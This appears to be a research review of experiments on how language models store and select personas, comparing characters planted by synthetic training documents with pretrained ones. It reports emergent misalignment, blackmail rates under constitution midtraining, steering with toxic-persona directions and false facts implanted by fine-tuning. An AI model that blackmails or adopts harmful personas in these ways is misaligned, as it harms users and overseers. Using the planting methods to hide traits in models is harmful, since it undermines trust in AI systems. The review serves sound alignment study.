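In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) give the best measurement of how a text's influence fades. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, inserting documents at known times in place of small parts of the data. They chose these documents at random, one from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The control was the original run, which used otherwise identical data.

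Training once on a new document raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.0221, making each token about 2% more probable on average (e^0.0221 ≈ 1.022). By the end of training, documents inserted during the first 4,000 of 23,852 steps had kept at most 21% of their peak effect, but the remaining effects of early and late documents differed little. The early documents arrived when each training step changed the model more, which apparently offset the longer time their effects had to fade. After full post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

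These figures describe how well a model predicts a particular text, which is much less than knowing a character. If characters fade in a similar way, experimenters measure planted characters near their peak and pretrained personas after most of their fading. Repetition complicates the comparison, because the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, up to 32, and a famous character appears in far more than 32 texts.

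Fine-tuning on new facts can also temporarily disrupt a model's recall of old ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a pretrained model learned facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed while it could still recall almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly eroded. When the model learned a second kind of fact, in which the facts had more in common with one another, its recall of older facts did not recover. Planted stories with a shared plot may resemble that second kind. If so, a test right after fine-tuning could understate the pretrained personas as well as overstate the planted one.

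Whether a character's influence on behaviour lasts depends on later training. Nutter and colleagues tested versions of Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, that another group had midtrained on documents about a constitution. Before chat training, the documents had cut the blackmail rate from 19% to zero. After supervised chat training, the rate was 31.5% with the documents and 37% without them. After reinforcement learning, it was 32.5% with them and 45% without. Grafting the same midtraining change onto the finished models cut the rate to about 1% or less, so the change was still effective, but post-training had undone most of it. In Anthropic's experiment the benefit lasted, but there the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness.

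Baines and colleagues found that a few contrary fine-tuning examples largely overrode a character learned in midtraining. They invented a trading world in which an AI dispatcher decides which crew gets each run, and midtrained the 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a dispatcher who follows a fair charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a control that had not been trained on the text about the charter. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the lowest price reduced these figures to 13% and 5% respectively, although the model could still recite the charter.

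This result looks like a failure of early planting, but persona selection predicts something similar. As in the earlier calculations, examples that fit both motives equally well can't favour either. Only the 164 examples where the motives conflict can, and they all favour the lowest price. The model may have kept the charter-following dispatcher but selected a different character.

Introducing text early in training can help when there is a lot of it. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), DatologyAI mixed 300 million tokens of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs into the pretraining of 1-billion-parameter models, then fine-tuned them on the same text. These models predicted new text in the field 0.8 to 2.0% better than models trained on it only in fine-tuning, and forgot less general knowledge, but they had also been trained on the text many more times. For smaller datasets, starting partway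 through pretraining worked better. A planted corpus of 6 million tokens is much smaller than any of these datasets.

### What an earlier start leaves unchanged

Inserting a character early in training can fix two of the differences between planted and pretrained characters. The model learns the character before it learns the Assistant, and learns it among so much other text that the character is less likely to be constantly active. The clearest example is the early-insertion version of Qwen3-14B, which distinguishes real names from made-up ones almost normally.

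The text is still machine-written, though Tice and colleagues at least used six different generators. The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* points out that nothing else in the corpus refers to such documents, and speculates that capable models will recognise them as fabricated. A reply cites Slocum and colleagues, who found that a source's credibility had little effect on what a model believed after fine-tuning. They used about 20 million tokens of training text, so the finding may not apply to billions. Even if no model ever notices that the documents are isolated, this makes them different from human-written texts about a character like Hamlet, which refer to one another.

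The experimenter also still chooses the character's traits. An AI that considers a harmful option and declines it in thousands of documents is a more consistent character than the AI of web text, at whatever stage the model is trained on those documents. Among these experiments, only removing ordinary text about AI changed a model's exposure to a character that nobody had designed for the purpose, and it removed a whole subject at once. A closer test of premise 3 would withhold the existing human-written texts about one minor fictional character from pretraining, then add them back at different stages of training in different copies of the model.

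## Comparing planted and pretrained characters inside the model

Pretraining several models with and without one character's texts would be expensive. A cheaper test of premise 3 is to compare how a finished model internally represents a planted character and a character from the web. If models store both kinds in the same way, the two representations should share something that representations of unrelated characters lack.

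### Persona directions and sparse autoencoder features

An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find a persona direction in this space, researchers average the activations from text that shows a trait, do the same for text that doesn't, and subtract:

*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without the trait)

Here *h* is an activation. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 2) for rude answers and (1, 2) for polite ones. The direction for rudeness would be (4, 0), because only the first number differs.

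Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a man named Alex who intends to cause harm and had the model write what he would do in various situations, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. For contrast, they did the same with a harmless Alex. Another model discarded any text that was incoherent or didn't show the requested trait. Researchers can use a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait to steer the model, or to measure the trait by checking how far a new activation lies along that direction.

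This method only finds traits that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have that limitation. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large fixed set of directions, using only a few at a time:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, and each feature consists of a direction *d* and a number *f* for how active that direction is. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most strongly. A label such as "toxic persona" is therefore an interpretation, and the feature may track a style or a topic instead of a character.

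### Three tests of sameness

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Probe transfer uses a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on activations. Researchers might train a probe to predict which of two tasks one character will choose, then apply it unchanged to another character. If the probe still predicts choices accurately, the model encodes some of that information in the same way for both characters.

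In cross-steering, researchers take a direction from one character and test whether adding it produces the other character's behaviour. It is the only one of the three tests that shows that a direction affects behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues used a similar method with a model they had fine-tuned to give unsafe advice. They compared its activations on safe and unsafe answers to the same medical prompts, then added the difference to the original model.

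#### How high a cosine has to be

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles. One of the Qwen3 models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has activations with 4,096 numbers. For random directions in that space, the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of

1 / √4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

A cosine of 0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero, so even a low value can rule out chance.

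A similarity higher than chance is only weak evidence, however, because real activations are not spread evenly through the space. Nadaf compared directions from separately trained misaligned versions of one model and found a cosine similarity of 0.90. The measured baseline was 0.11, well above the 0.014 typical of random directions in that model's 5,120 dimensions.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) shows why a low cosine similarity is hard to interpret even when it is above chance. The study looked for features that changed when a model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The main misalignment feature had a cosine similarity of 0.171 with a toxic persona direction, roughly ten times the chance level. But its similarity with a refusal direction was 0.175, so these values don't show that the feature represents a toxic character in particular.

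#### A bias that both corpora share

Planted corpora usually come from the same generator and have the same format, and narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of such things even on unrelated text. These traces can make unrelated characters look alike. Suppose that fine-tuning on two characters changes a model's average activations by

*d*₁ = 3*b* + *a*₁

*d*₂ = 3*b* + *a*₂

where *b* is the shared bias of the corpora, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the parts specific to each character. All three have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the characters have nothing in common. But the bias contributes 3 × 3 = 9 to the dot product, and each change has length √(9 + 1) = √10. The cosine is therefore

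9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9

To correct for this, the experimenter trains another copy of the model on the same kind of corpus, but about a character with no distinctive traits. That should change the activations by about 3*b*. Subtracting this change from the other two leaves *a*₁ and *a*₂, whose cosine is 0.

When the comparison is with a pretrained persona, the same bias has the opposite effect. The model learned that persona from human writing, so its direction doesn't contain *b*. Suppose the first planted character matches the persona perfectly, so that the persona's direction is simply *a*₁. Without the correction, the cosine would be only

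1 / √10 ≈ 0.32

and with it, the cosine would be 1. An uncorrected comparison could therefore make two unrelated planted characters look nearly identical and a perfect match with a pretrained persona look weak.

With only two planted characters, subtracting their average instead of using a neutral corpus makes their vectors exact opposites whatever the characters are like, because it leaves (*a*₁ − *a*₂)/2 for one and (*a*₂ − *a*₁)/2 for the other. The distortion shrinks with more characters: if *n* unrelated characters have vectors of equal length, subtracting their average gives any two of them a cosine of −1/(*n* − 1) instead of 0. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* subtracts an average over as many as 1,000 personas, which makes the distortion negligible.

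The correction can also remove too much. If the neutral character is helpful and polite, subtracting it removes those traits from the planted character too. A low cosine also doesn't prove that two characters are unrelated. According to *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026), a plain cosine can miss persona structure in dialogue that a trained probe finds in the same activations.

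### Personas from pretraining

The best evidence on when persona directions form comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who examined 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in training. They looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, and found usable ones within the first 0.22% of pretraining. That is still about 13 billion tokens, some two thousand times as much text as one of the sabotage corpora. The method works only on a model that can write coherently, so the directions may exist even earlier.

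The evil trait was near full strength very early in pretraining, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The trait directions also kept changing. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, yet they could still steer the finished chat-tuned model. Two directions can therefore have much the same effect even if their cosine similarity is fairly low.

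Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly a model expresses these traits but doesn't create them. This is good support for the part of persona selection about pretraining, but the directions don't always persist. In a second model, Apertus-8B, directions for evil extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat-tuned version.

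Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the toxic persona feature without choosing the traits in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text, ranked the features by how much more active they became after harmful fine-tuning, and steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000. Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. The toxic persona feature responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and also to jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play a role. Several of the others concern sarcasm or satire.

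This feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. It also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the models still showed no misalignment in tests. One would expect this early change if a persona gains probability before it becomes likely enough to appear in the model's outputs.

Reinforcement learning is another argument for selection. Fine-tuning on bad answers gives a model thousands of words that could teach it a new character, whereas a reward is a single number. But rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers also made it broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues suggest that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

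But different features changed GPT-4o's behavior in different ways. Steering with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with a satire feature did make it less accurate. None of the fine-tuned models behaved quite like a model steered with any one feature. They may have combined several personas, or the features may be parts of characters. Wang and colleagues also did not observe these personas originating in pretraining, but propose it as a plausible explanation.

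Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning depends on a structure that existed beforehand. To find one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, he had the model process identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Since the answers were the same, any difference had to come from the model's representation of the speaker. Only about 18% of the resulting structure overlapped with a corresponding structure for writing style.

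Removing this structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced such answers up to 45.4% of the time. Random structures of the same size had neither effect. But removing the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked more than a persona. Because the structure came from a chat-tuned model, it could have formed in post-training.

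In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested where a misalignment direction comes from by moving it between two Qwen2.5 models that shared only their pretraining. The receiving model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Steering experiments need this kind of control because almost any large change to a model's activations can produce some bad answers. The effect is small, but it suggests that at least part of the direction comes from pretraining.

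### Comparisons with implanted material

No published study appears to directly compare a model's representation of a planted character with its representation of a pretrained persona. *Story Imprinting* comes close, inferring from the university experiment that GPT-4.1 represents the Assistant as similar to people from elite universities. But it bases this inference on the model's behaviour, and distinguishes its method from comparing activations.

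#### Planted facts

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model represents planted facts the same way it represents facts it already knew. They trained a probe to separate ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the planted facts. For all but the most implausible of these, the probe usually classified the planted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. It gave similar results when the falsehood appeared only in the prompt, although the model readily gave up those beliefs when challenged. A planted character could likewise pass a simple probe test and still be much less robust than a pretrained one.

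For a stricter test, they looked for any direction that could separate planted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They planted 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B, along with 20 true ones so that a probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting that a fact was planted. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

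One of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than web text, so the probe may have detected their style rather than disbelief. The bee-obsessed helper would probably also be easy to tell from a pretrained character, but that wouldn't show that the model uses the two differently.

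#### Playing a character and sharing its beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied characters instead of isolated facts. They used ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each one, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the character's voice. They then used probes to check whether the model now represented the character's false beliefs as true. One such belief is that light travels through an invisible aether. On their scale, false statements score 0 on average and true statements score 1.

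The fine-tuned models answered questions about their identity in character 98.4% of the time, but the probe scores for the false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards true. Open Character Training, a more intensive method, had a larger effect. It trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on self-descriptions in character. Emergent misalignment, caused here by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, had the largest effect on the probe scores.

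| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement of false statements towards true | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a character's voice | +0.05 | 14.2% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% |
| Bad medical advice (emergent misalignment) | +0.28 | 56% |

The figures for the characters cover beliefs common in the character's time, while the +0.28 covers statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them. Emergent misalignment had its strongest effect on those statements and barely changed the results for neutral ones. It still had the larger effect when the researchers gave character models the same amount of training, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

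Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a historical figure selects a character the model has already learned, while emergent misalignment partly changes what the model represents as true. That would be a problem for premise 4, which compares the cue in an experiment with ordinary fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on Darwin barely changes what the model represents as true, but training on bad advice changes it substantially, the two may be different processes.

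A simpler explanation may be that the character models had a prompt that specified which character to play, so the character's beliefs could stay separate from the model's own. Emergent misalignment changes the Assistant itself, without any such prompt. But Open Character Training also used a prompt and moved the scores more than twice as far, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

None of these characters was planted in the sense used here, because the model knew Darwin from the web. The results mainly show that a claimed identity reveals little. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same in behaviour. It used four methods to induce Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in GPT-4.1, and every version introduced itself as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version based on examples in the prompt refused, while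 the fine-tuned versions gave harmful advice. To get planted and pretrained characters of equal strength, experimenters should therefore match them on several behaviours, not just on whether the model uses the right name.

#### A villain from the training data

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* offers a partial comparison that does involve a character taught through fine-tuning. Training examples that moved a model's activations further along an existing evil direction led to a more evil character after fine-tuning. Examples written for an evil character moved the activations further than incorrect advice did. So an evil character taught through fine-tuning can use a direction the model already had. This is the easiest case, however, because evil is a familiar trait and the character had no invented habits.

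### An experiment that would compare them directly

The experimenter could choose a fictional character the model already knows, who is sarcastic and distrusts doctors, and invent a twin with a new name and the same two traits. Two more invented characters would serve as controls, one with the opposite traits and one with no distinctive traits. The same generators would write a corpus for each of the three invented characters. The experimenter would mix each corpus with plenty of ordinary text and train a separate copy of the model on it, stopping when the twin's traits appeared about as often as the original character's.

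The experimenter would compute the directions by having the model process the same answers under each character's name, as in Nadaf's method, and would then subtract the neutral character's direction from each. The experiment would also need many pairs of pretrained characters for comparison, some with shared traits and some without. A corrected cosine of 0.4 between a planted and a pretrained character would suggest a close resemblance if similar pretrained characters typically scored 0.4, but not if they scored 0.8.

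The pretrained character's direction should come from both the original model and the fine-tuned one, because planting can distort what the model already knew. Nutter and colleagues trained the chat-tuned Qwen3-14B on documents about a fictional AI system and used a probe to measure how clearly the model distinguished real names from made-up ones. The gap between the two fell from 30.0 points to 9.7, mostly because real names scored as less real.

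The twin should also have one habit that the original lacks, such as talking about bees. The corpus would never show this habit and the sarcasm together. Because of the reversal curse, some stories would introduce a sarcastic person and then give the twin's name, while others would give the name first and then show the talk about bees. If sarcasm then led the model to talk about bees, it must have connected the two through the character. In the earlier test with sarcasm and numbered lists, the same stories contained both the manner and the animal, so the model could have linked them directly.

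| Measurement | If the model stores both kinds of character alike | If it learned only separate links |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected cosine between the twin and the original | As high as for pretrained characters with the same traits | No higher than for unrelated characters |
| Probe trained on the original's choices and applied to the twin | Works as well as between similar pretrained characters | Adds nothing beyond the overlap in their choices |
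| Sarcasm direction from the original model, added to the fine-tuned one | More sarcasm and more talk about bees | More sarcasm only |
| Twin's direction, added to the original model | Sarcasm and distrust of doctors, but no bees | Little change beyond that from a random direction |

The last row has no bees in either column because the original model never learned that habit. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) proposes that persona directions act as gateways to processes already stored in a model's parameters. If so, a direction can't produce a habit the model never stored, and a failure to transfer an invented habit wouldn't show whether the two characters are alike.

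### What a match would mean for selection

A match on all these measurements would support the claim that models store planted and pretrained characters alike. It would be weaker evidence that models select them alike, because these tests compare only the results of selection. A model about to give a sarcastic answer may have similar activations whether it has selected a sarcastic character or learned to be sarcastic in one kind of situation. Measuring before the answer begins helps, though the model may already be preparing its answer.

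Two characters can also share parts inside the model without being alike. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict how much the ordinary Assistant liked each task. They then applied the probe to an evil persona created by a prompt. The two personas' preferences correlated at −0.146, so if the probe had measured only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have correlated negatively with the evil persona's. They correlated at +0.243.

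The model apparently represents the personas' preferences in partly the same way, even though the personas like different things. The Assistant's direction also steered the choices of all six other personas in the main test. On open-ended prompts, adding it seemed to make the evil persona more evil but did not make the Assistant measurably more evil. Gilg and colleagues found similar transfer between fine-tuned characters in a smaller Llama model. Successful probe transfer and steering can therefore show that two characters share a system for representing preferences without showing that they have the same traits.

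Selection makes a more specific prediction about how the model responds to evidence. An experimenter could give the model one, two or four sarcastic messages and track the odds of both the twin and the original. Their starting odds might differ, but if the model selects them in the same way, equally informative cues should multiply those odds by similar amounts. The activations should change before the behaviour does, and blocking that change should prevent the behaviour from shifting. These results would support premise 3 much more directly than a high cosine similarity would.

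It would still leave open whether ordinary fine-tuning works by selection, and a result from Drake and Eberstadt complicates the claim that it does. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. LoRA, which trains only added parameters, moved the model's activations towards the misalignment direction, and the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. Training all the parameters moved the activations slightly away from that direction, and the model gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time. The formula for persona selection depends on the starting probabilities and the training examples. Both were the same in the two runs, so a complete account of selection would also have to explain why the training method matters.

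## Showing that something can happen and showing why it happens

Planted-character experiments have shown that a language model can learn about a character from text and later behave like that character. One clear success is an existence proof that this can happen. Persona explanations of emergent misalignment make a different claim, about why a model trained on insecure code starts to recommend violence. The experiments show that such an explanation is possible, but they don't show that it is correct, because other explanations may also be possible.

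### Artificial experiments as tests of a theory

Psychologists have long argued about laboratory experiments that resemble nothing in ordinary life. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended them in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*. He pointed out that many experimenters are testing what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, and don't intend to generalise to the world. A result can also be interesting because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does. And when experimenters do generalise, the artificial setting may strengthen their case.

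This is a good defence of the stories about bees and crows. Persona selection gives some reason to expect the Assistant to take after characters who resemble it, and the experiment tested this with habits that only the stories could have taught. The test doesn't require helpful people who constantly talk about bees to be common on the web. The artificial setting also strengthens the sabotage experiment. The stories there were about humans, the test conversations looked nothing like them, and the planted behaviour went against the Assistant's earlier training. The model adopted it anyway, so the effect is unlikely to depend on a close match between training and test.

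Mook's defence covers the step from a theory to a laboratory result. The argument from planted characters to emergent misalignment also needs a step from the laboratory result to ordinary fine-tuning, and that step depends on how similar the two cases are.

### What each premise needs

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of evidence in research that describes AI failures in human terms such as "deception". Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate, in a given setting and according to a given judge. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in realistic use. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, and getting it requires intervening on the supposed cause and testing other explanations. A study can provide strong evidence about a narrow cause without showing any harm in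 realistic use.

The cause of a model's habit can be a training dataset or something inside the model. When researchers swap the animals in the stories and the Assistant's habit changes accordingly, they show that the stories caused the habit, but not that the model stored a character and used it to produce the habit. Planted-character experiments often give strong evidence that the dataset is the cause, which can make the evidence about the inside of the model look stronger than it is.

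The four premises therefore need different evidence:

| Premise | Evidence it needs | What an existence proof adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Given one trait of a planted character, a model shows the others | Tests with many characters and models, including traits that never appear together in the corpus | Shows that it can happen, but not how often |
| 2. The model does this by selecting a stored character | An intervention on the supposed character that changes all its traits together | Little, because separate links could give the same answers |
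| 3. Models store and select pretrained personas in the same way | The same cues and interventions for both kinds of character | Nothing about pretrained personas |
| 4. Ordinary fine-tuning supplies a comparable cue | A change in what an ordinary dataset implies about its author, with everything else constant | Nothing about ordinary datasets |

The closest existing test of premise 4 presented insecure code as material for a security course. It gave conflicting results in GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model.

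### The extrapolator's circle

Premise 3 has another problem. To judge whether planted characters are a good guide to pretrained personas, researchers need to know how models store and select pretrained personas, but they wouldn't need the planted characters if they already knew that.

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about how biologists and social scientists generalise from cases they can study to cases they can't. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews the book and argues that many problems in research on language models are problems of extrapolation.

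Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple version. Suppose that in one population X causes Y through an intermediate step:

X → Z → Y

Suppose X causes Y in one population, and a researcher wants to know whether it also does in a second. The researcher could check that X causes Z and that Z causes Y in the second population, but those checks would already show that X causes Y there, without any evidence from the first. For personas, X is text about a character, Z is a stored character and Y is the model's behaviour.

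Steel's solution is to compare only the steps where the two cases are most likely to differ. The main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, which cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers couldn't ethically feed them to people. People who had been exposed to aflatoxins did get liver cancer more often, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. So researchers compared how rats, mice and humans break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, so it couldn't show which animal humans were more like. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not, so rats were the better guide to the effect on humans.

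A model's final answers are poor evidence of whether planted characters resemble pretrained ones. Both can affect the answers, but so can a learned habit with no character behind it. It would be more informative to compare how the model represents the speaker just before it answers, and to test whether blocking that representation stops the behaviour. Researchers have run such blocking experiments on emergent misalignment, but apparently not on an invented character with an arbitrary habit.

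#### Which cases the circle affects most

Khosrowi distinguishes attributive from predictive extrapolation. In attributive extrapolation, researchers have seen both the suspected cause and the effect in the case they care about, and want to know whether the first caused the second. In predictive extrapolation, they have seen neither. Khosrowi argues that Steel's method is unlikely to help with prediction, at least with the statistical data that economists prefer.

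Explanations of emergent misalignment are closer to the attributive kind, because researchers already know both the training data and the resulting behaviour. They can also repeat the fine-tuning with different data, whereas toxicologists can't run such experiments on people. This lets researchers test premise 4 without relying on planted characters. The circularity is a bigger problem for premise 3, because repeating pretraining is so expensive.

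König and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of training recipes. They define the effect that researchers want to know as

τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the recipe for training a model, *a* is a change to that recipe, and *y*(*a*) and *y*(∅) are the outcomes with and without the change. E means the average over random variation between runs. For a pretrained persona, the change would be adding human-written texts about the character to the pretraining corpus. A planted-character experiment instead fine-tunes a finished model on machine-written texts about a different character, so even a flawless experiment measures only the effect of fine-tuning.

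Besides this threat to construct validity, using a small model in place of a large one threatens an experiment's external validity. The most direct check on a substitute experiment is to run the real one and compare the results. Researchers could do this by pretraining small models with and without one character's texts. They would still have to assume that any agreement between the two experiments holds in larger models, and König and colleagues report that forecasts from small models can fail when the mix of training data changes.

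### Rival explanations

At least three explanations other than persona selection could account for why narrow training has broad effects. One is that fine-tuning might push a model along a general trait direction, such as harmfulness, without selecting any character. Everything that depends on this direction would then change, which would explain why training on bad medical advice leads to bad financial advice. But it would not explain why sarcasm leads to talk about bees, because only the stories connect the two.

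Fine-tuning might also weaken the safety training that a chat-tuned model received earlier. In that case, the model would already have been able to give the harmful answers, and many kinds of unusual data might bring them out. But this can't explain why a model trained on old bird names said the United States has 38 states, since safety training had not been suppressing that answer.

A third possibility is pattern matching over shared features. The model learns to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation, and does so again whenever its internal state is similar enough. Li and colleagues found that test questions closer to the training data got more evil answers, which fits this explanation. This alternative is the hardest to distinguish from persona selection, because the speaker's character is one of the things that can make two situations similar.

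### How much a success should count

Suppose that persona selection and a single rival are equally probable at the start, at 0.50 each. Suppose also, to use invented numbers, that a planted-character experiment would succeed with probability 0.9 if persona selection were true and 0.6 if the rival were true. After a success, the probability of persona selection is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

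The increase is small because the rival also made success likely. Now consider a test that would succeed with probability 0.8 under persona selection but only 0.1 under the rival:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

Persona selection was slightly less likely to pass this test, but passing it counts for much more because the rival would probably have failed.

With the same invented numbers, a failed planted-character experiment would have lowered the theory's probability from 0.50 to 0.20. The experiment therefore tests the theory, as Mook's defence requires, even though a success raises that probability only slightly.

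Repeating the experiment with similar stories and tests adds less evidence than independent experiments would. If a learned link between a situation and a response explains the talk about bees, it probably explains the talk about otters as well. Five independent successes would each multiply the odds by 1.5, for a total factor of about 7.6, and raise the probability to 0.88, but five similar experiments would raise it less.

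These calculations also assume that someone chose the probabilities before seeing the result. That is hard with persona selection, because it can be made to fit many odd results afterwards. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then, in the same answer, correct. People don't often contradict themselves like this. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model was trying to portray the Assistant but had learned contradictory things about it.

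In another example from Marks and colleagues, the user's message said that a coin flip would decide between one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks and one of its least preferred. The model was continuing the user's message, so it was not writing as the Assistant. It had the coin land on the side for the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave each side a probability of about 50%. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text and that the underlying model has preferences of its own. They don't think such observations give much reason to favor one explanation over another.

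### Measuring misalignment after ordinary fine-tuning

A direct test on ordinary fine-tuning needs a reliable measure of misalignment. Usually a language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

Gupta and colleagues tested how much the details matter. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 conversations that expressed unpopular tastes in areas such as art, music and architecture, with no harmful content. They then scored the model's answers to eight unrelated questions in several ways.

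| Judge | How they obtained the score | Misaligned, scores on the cut-off excluded | Misaligned, scores on the cut-off included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Most probable score | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Average of possible scores, weighted by probability | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Score it gave | 8.0% | 12.9% |

The rate for the same set of answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. For another model, trained on bad legal advice, counting scores exactly at the cut-off raised the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%. Two studies may therefore report different rates because they used different judges, and a theory that predicts a particular rate has to specify the judge too.

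The training data was harmless, yet with the weighted average, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned. A second harmless dataset, of 200 questions and answers on subjects such as manure and stool samples, produced a rate of 4.52%. Gupta and colleagues compare these rates with 4.01% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. If a harmful dataset produces a rate of about 5%, the harmful content may have contributed little.

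This fits the idea that unusual data weakens safety training, but Gupta and colleagues caution that it doesn't rule out general damage or a persona as the cause. A defender of persona selection could argue that people with unpopular tastes tend to be contrarian, and that contrarians say more harmful things. To test this, researchers could predict how much lower the misalignment rate should be in a second model trained on popular tastes written in the same style, then train that model.

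### Predicting the spread of a trait without a character

Mukherjee and colleagues were able to predict how far unsafe advice and sycophancy would spread without saying who the character was. For them, a persona is just a consistent pattern of behaviour that has a short description. Their forecasts use the equation

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is how often the model shows the trait on the subject of its training data, and p_out is how often it does so on another subject. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The researchers estimate α and β separately for each pair of subjects.

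Suppose that α is −0.5 and β is 0.8 for medicine and cooking. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time should then give unsafe cooking advice about 31% of the time. If the medical rate is 84%, the cooking rate should be about 62%.

The slope β measures how much the second rate changes with the first. Common training settings barely affected it. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the size of the LoRA update or the penalty on large parameters changed β by at most 0.13. These settings could reduce the spread of unsafe advice, but mostly because the model learned less of it.

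The choice of layers to train mattered more. When the researchers trained only the last three layers of the same model, β was lower for all ten pairs of subjects that involved unsafe advice, by a median of 0.28. In OLMo-3-7B, trained on medical advice and tested on extreme sports, β was 1.15 when they trained only the first three layers, 0.82 when they trained the whole model and 0.69 when they trained only the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

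This is hard for persona selection to explain, for the same reason as the difference Drake and Eberstadt found between LoRA and full training. One possible reply is that the later layers can learn to produce unsafe advice without changing how the model represents the speaker. But then some fine-tuning changes behaviour without selecting a persona, and persona selection would need to explain when this happens.

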